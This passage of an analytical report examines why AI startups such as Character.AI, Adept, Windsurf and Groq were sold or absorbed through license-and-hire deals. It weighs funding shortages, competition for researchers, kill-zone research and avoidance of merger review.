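There is direct evidence of a funding problem only for Character.AI. The evidence on Adept, Inflection and Covariant is mixed. Nobody has reported that investors refused to fund a cheaper version of Adept's plan. Inflection had little revenue but had cash, and Covariant reportedly accepted a price below its last valuation. All three might have raised money on worse terms.

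Windsurf, Scale AI, Groq and Cursor could probably have raised more money. Each had recent interest from investors, a competing bidder or a higher price than a desperate seller could expect. Too little is public about Run:ai's finances to judge with confidence whether it could have done the same.

### Why famous deals are a poor sample

These nine deals attracted attention because they were large, unusual or disputed, so they cannot show how common distress sales are. Even a complete list of sales would not show whether a shortage of money makes startups more likely to sell, because it would leave out the startups that did not sell. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 startups are short of money, and that 30 of those 300 sell in a year, along with 70 of the other 700. The list would include 30 sales by startups short of money, but the shortage would have made no difference, because a tenth of each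 group sold.

A fair test would also include startups that did not sell. Some were short of money, like Stability AI in 2023, and others were well funded, like Cursor's owner when it refused to sell to OpenAI.

Little is also publicly known about most small sales. In the year to mid-2025, at least 423 US startups sold themselves to other venture-backed private companies, but only a couple of dozen of these deals had a public price, according to a Crunchbase News article reprinted by CryptoRank (2025). Distress may be more common among such startups. Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer who represents startups in sales, says in another article reprinted by CryptoRank (2025) that sellers often could not raise another round. She describes deals in which a larger company buys the startup's assets and hires one to three members of its founding team. Her clients are more typical of sellers than Groq is, though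 they are not a random sample.

### Startup sales in good and bad years

Sales of US startups fell when venture funding collapsed after 2021, which suggests that scarce funding alone is not enough to make more startups sell. According to PitchBook and NVCA, US exits fell from 2,068 in 2021 to 1,201 in 2023, then rose to 1,578 in 2025 as funding recovered. These totals include stock market listings, which were unusually common in 2021 but made up less than a fifth of exits that year. Even if there were no listings in 2023, sales fell by at least a quarter.

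Buyers had also pulled back. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, an analysis for the Dutch research group SOMO, Çavuş counts about 48 purchases by the largest technology firms in 2019 and 13 in 2023, and attributes the drop to high interest rates and tougher merger enforcement in the United States. More owners may have wanted to sell in 2023, but they had fewer buyers.

It is harder to tell whether sellers accepted lower prices. The total value of US exits fell from $865 billion in 2021 to $117 billion in 2023, but much of that drop came from a decline in large listings. PitchBook and NVCA expect many ordinary startups to accept prices well below those of the 2021 boom. Statistics on down rounds miss many of these companies because, as Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Fortune (2026), companies that cannot raise money on strong terms are mostly not raising any.

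Sales of very young startups have since reached a record. *200 Startups on Carta Were Acquired in Q3 2025* (Walker, 2025) reports that about half of those companies had raised only seed or pre-seed money. In the first half of 2025, sales of companies on Carta rose by about 18 per cent from a year earlier, and *Early Stage Startup Acquisitions Jumped 30 Percent in H1 2025* (Walker, 2025) finds that early-stage companies accounted for all of the increase. Some probably sold because they could not raise a second round. But the increase came as venture funding was growing quickly, and buyers had more to spend. OpenAI and the data company Databricks, for example, both raised at least $10 billion before making purchases.

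Research on earlier downturns shows that early-stage startups lose funding first. *Financial Distancing*, by Howell, Lerner and colleagues, found that early-stage venture activity fell by 38 per cent in the first two months after COVID-19 reached the United States, while late-stage activity changed little. It found the same pattern in recessions from 1976 to 2017. A later version, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), used four decades of US patents and found that investors in the main startup hubs respond to downturns by moving early-stage money to less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit.

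A young AI developer with large bills and no revenue is the kind of company that would lose out. But Howell and her co-authors measured funding and innovation, not sales of startups, so their results do not show how many startups are sold when money becomes scarce. A direct test would take similar startups that entered a downturn with different amounts of cash and compare how many were sold and at what price.

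### Who buys AI startups

Counts of AI startup sales differ because data firms define AI and a sale differently, but all of them have risen. Mergermarket counted 454 deals worldwide in 2024, 53 per cent more than in 2023, and another 240 by 2 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup M&A Deal Volume and Valuation Hit Records* (2025). CB Insights counted 177 in the second quarter of 2025, about twice the quarterly average since 2020, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tech Exits in H1 2025* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that PitchBook had counted a record 317 AI exits in 2025 by early October.

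The largest technology firms make few of these purchases. Çavuş counts 19 acquisitions by such firms across all industries in 2024. Even if all 19 had been of AI startups, they would have made up about 4 per cent of Mergermarket's total. In 2025 the firms made at least 25 purchases, 15 of them in AI-related markets. PitchBook's *Building, backing, and buying AI in 2026* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple made 33 purchases in 2017 and 12 in the part of 2026 it covers.

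Walker, by contrast, names "Big Tech" first among the main buyers of startups, ahead of private equity firms and other startups. He probably uses the term more broadly. Salesforce, which sells business software, made 10 acquisitions in 2025, according to CB Insights figures in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026).

Counting purchases also understates the role of the largest firms, because SOMO's tracker leaves out most license-and-hire deals. These deals are rare but can be very large. Nvidia paid Groq $17 billion, equal to about a third of the value of all the AI startup deals that Mergermarket recorded in 2024.

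Other startups buy far more companies than large technology firms do. The 423 sales that Crunchbase counted equal roughly a quarter to a third of PitchBook's yearly total of US exits, although the two databases do not match exactly. The finance chief of Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers, told Dina that acquisitions are "explicitly part of how we accelerate what we're building". A startup that cannot raise its next round may therefore sell to a better-funded startup, so sales to large technology firms are a poor measure of how many startups are in trouble.

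### Whether large purchases scare off later investors

Purchases by large firms could also make funding scarce. Investors call a field a "kill zone" when they hesitate to fund startups in it because a dominant firm is too close. *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) examined nine purchases of software companies for more than $500 million each, seven by Google and two by Facebook, between 2006 and 2018. It measured investment in similar startups as a share of all venture investment in software.

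In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by more than 40 per cent, and the relative number of deals fell by more than 20 per cent. Investment fell about three times as much after purchases by Google or Facebook as it did after 178 large software purchases by other companies. Zingales and his co-authors suggest that people are slow to switch to a new platform if they expect a large firm to buy it and offer them its features anyway. The new platform then attracts fewer users and sells for a lower price. But nine purchases are a small sample, and investment in those fields was already declining.

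*Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, used a broader sample. It compared product markets where Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM had bought a company against similar markets where none of them had. Over the five years after the first purchase, the rate at which new companies entered fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the comparison markets, both in the United States and in the EU. Venture funding in the EU fell by 56 per cent relative to the comparison markets, although the difference became statistically significant only from the sixth year. Investment in the American markets had been unusually high before the first purchase, so part of the later fall there may have been a return to normal. *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, by Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), also found a clear negative effect on investment,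 using several hundred purchases by the same firms except IBM.

Bauer and Prado found the opposite in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, which analysed 32,367 venture deals and 392 purchases by the five largest firms from 2010 to 2020. In the four quarters after a purchase, the number of US venture deals in the same industry segment rose by 21.1 per cent and funding by 30.7 per cent. The effect usually faded after a few quarters, and the results for the United States and Europe were weaker when they used a method better suited to establishing cause.

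Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, studied 2,023 US startups that were sold between 2014 and 2016. Average venture investment in startups closely related to those sold roughly tripled, compared with investment in startups related to similar companies that had stayed independent. They argue that investors take a purchase as a sign that a field is promising. They matched startups by age, funding and number of rounds, which may not fully account for how fashionable each field was. They disclose that Jin had worked at Amazon and that she and Wagman had consulted for some of the companies covered.

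Differences in timing explain part of the conflict. Bauer and Prado looked mainly at the first year, while Koski and her co-authors followed markets for five years or more, so both could be right if funding rises at first and falls later. The type of purchase also matters. Zingales and his co-authors studied only very large purchases by two dominant platforms, after which investors might reasonably have thought that the platform had already won the market. Jin and her co-authors studied mostly ordinary buyers. They found no significant difference when the buyer was one of the five largest technology firms, but those firms made only 1.42 per cent of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, the sample would contain only about 30 of their purchases, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

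Phillips and Zhdanov (2019), in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity around the World*, studied venture activity and takeover law in 48 countries between 1985 and 2014. Venture activity grew by about 40 to 50 per cent more in countries that made takeovers easier than in those that did not, and it declined in US states that passed laws against hostile takeovers. The published version, *Venture Capital Investments, Merger Activity, and Competition Laws around the World* (2024), also finds less venture activity where competition laws are stricter. These results support the view that investors value the chance to sell. They concern takeovers in general, so a kill zone could still exist around a few dominant firms.

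The AI deals have not produced an obvious kill zone so far. Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, listed in the first half of 2026 at a valuation of $34.3 billion, five times its value a year earlier, even though Nvidia had just absorbed Groq's team. Its shares later fell below the offer price. Cognition, which bought what was left of Windsurf, has reached a valuation of $26 billion. But the studies that found harm measured effects over several years, and the first of these AI deals took place in 2024.

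### How long acquired staff stay

Large firms that buy startups for their staff often lose those workers quickly. J. Daniel Kim, a management professor at Wharton, used US Census data to compare workers who joined a company through an acquisition with similar workers the same company had hired normally. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, reports that 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12 per cent of the regular hires. Kim's data cover 3,700 startup acquisitions between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, according to Recruiting News Network.

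Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect was strongest among the best employees, even though buyers usually offer shares that take three or four years to earn. He argues that acquired workers leave because they never chose their new employer. The published paper, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), finds that the gap was smaller when workers had been at the startup longer, when the founders stayed together, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

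These findings suggest that license-and-hire deals have a commercial advantage unrelated to merger review. Each recruit accepts an offer, usually alongside the founders, so the buyer does not have to take on people who would rather work elsewhere. By Kim's account, these recruits should stay longer than workers who come with a purchased company. Noam Shazeer and David Luan, the best-known examples, both left within two years, but they are famous founders with many other offers, so their departures are weak evidence about ordinary engineers. Kim's data also end long before the current competition for AI researchers.

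### Weighing the causes

The strongest argument that funding drove the deals is the high cost of computing. It applies to Character.AI and, less clearly, to Adept. Fortune (2025) expected high computing costs and thin margins to lead to more acquisitions and acqui-hires in 2026. Cursor also needed computing power but did not lack investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had larger computing bills than any startup in the table and obtained computing by selling minority stakes, so high computing costs do not by themselves force a startup to give up its team.

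Competition for scarce researchers explains the high prices better. PitchBook and NVCA describe the people who can build the most advanced AI as scarce and concentrated on the American West Coast. Windsurf is the clearest comparison, because two buyers split it within days. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and a small part of the staff, while Çavuş cites an estimate that Cognition paid $250 million for everything else. The price gap is still almost tenfold, although it exaggerates the difference in value because the remaining business had just lost its leaders and had little bargaining power.

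A large firm might also want to reduce competition for researchers. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke use a theoretical model to show that a firm may buy a startup to remove a specialist's main alternative employer and so hold down pay. The very large pay packages in these deals make that motive look unlikely in the short run, but it could still matter later, when recruits negotiate their next contract and have fewer employers to choose from.

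The wish to avoid merger review is a better explanation than computing costs or scarce researchers for why the parties avoided a full purchase. Every license-and-hire deal in the table had a reported or alleged price above the main US reporting threshold, so Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia would probably have had to report full purchases of the same startups. Avoiding European review is less of a reason for most small deals. Of the 25 purchases that Çavuş counted in 2025, only Google's purchase of the security company Wiz required notification to the European Commission.

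The Wiz deal also shows that a large firm will accept a review when it wants the whole business. Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz after a 2024 attempt reportedly failed because of antitrust concerns. License-and-hire deals have continued even though NVCA sees US merger enforcement becoming lighter. This suggests that buyers also value the speed of these deals and the freedom to choose staff, although the deals are quick partly because they avoid a review.

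The weak market for listings explains less. Excluding the very largest listings, J.P. Morgan expects US companies to raise $60 billion to $70 billion by listing in 2026, compared with $31 billion in 2024 and $155 billion in 2021. But Inflection and Adept had too little revenue to list even in a good year. A weak market matters more for mature companies such as Scale AI, whose shareholders had waited years for cash. It may also be affecting newer deals. PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (October 2026) cited reports that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection and Amazon to buy Decart, and said the reports supported PitchBook's view that AI companies tend to sell themselves rather than list.

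If investors in 2024 had offered every AI startup another round at its old valuation, Character.AI might not have needed Google, and Adept might have kept its original plan for longer. Google would still have wanted Shazeer, and would probably have had to offer even more. More venture money would have made little difference to Groq or Scale AI. If the law had treated licensing a startup's technology and hiring its team as an acquisition, Microsoft and Amazon might have bought whole companies or made fewer deals, but Character.AI would still have been short of money.
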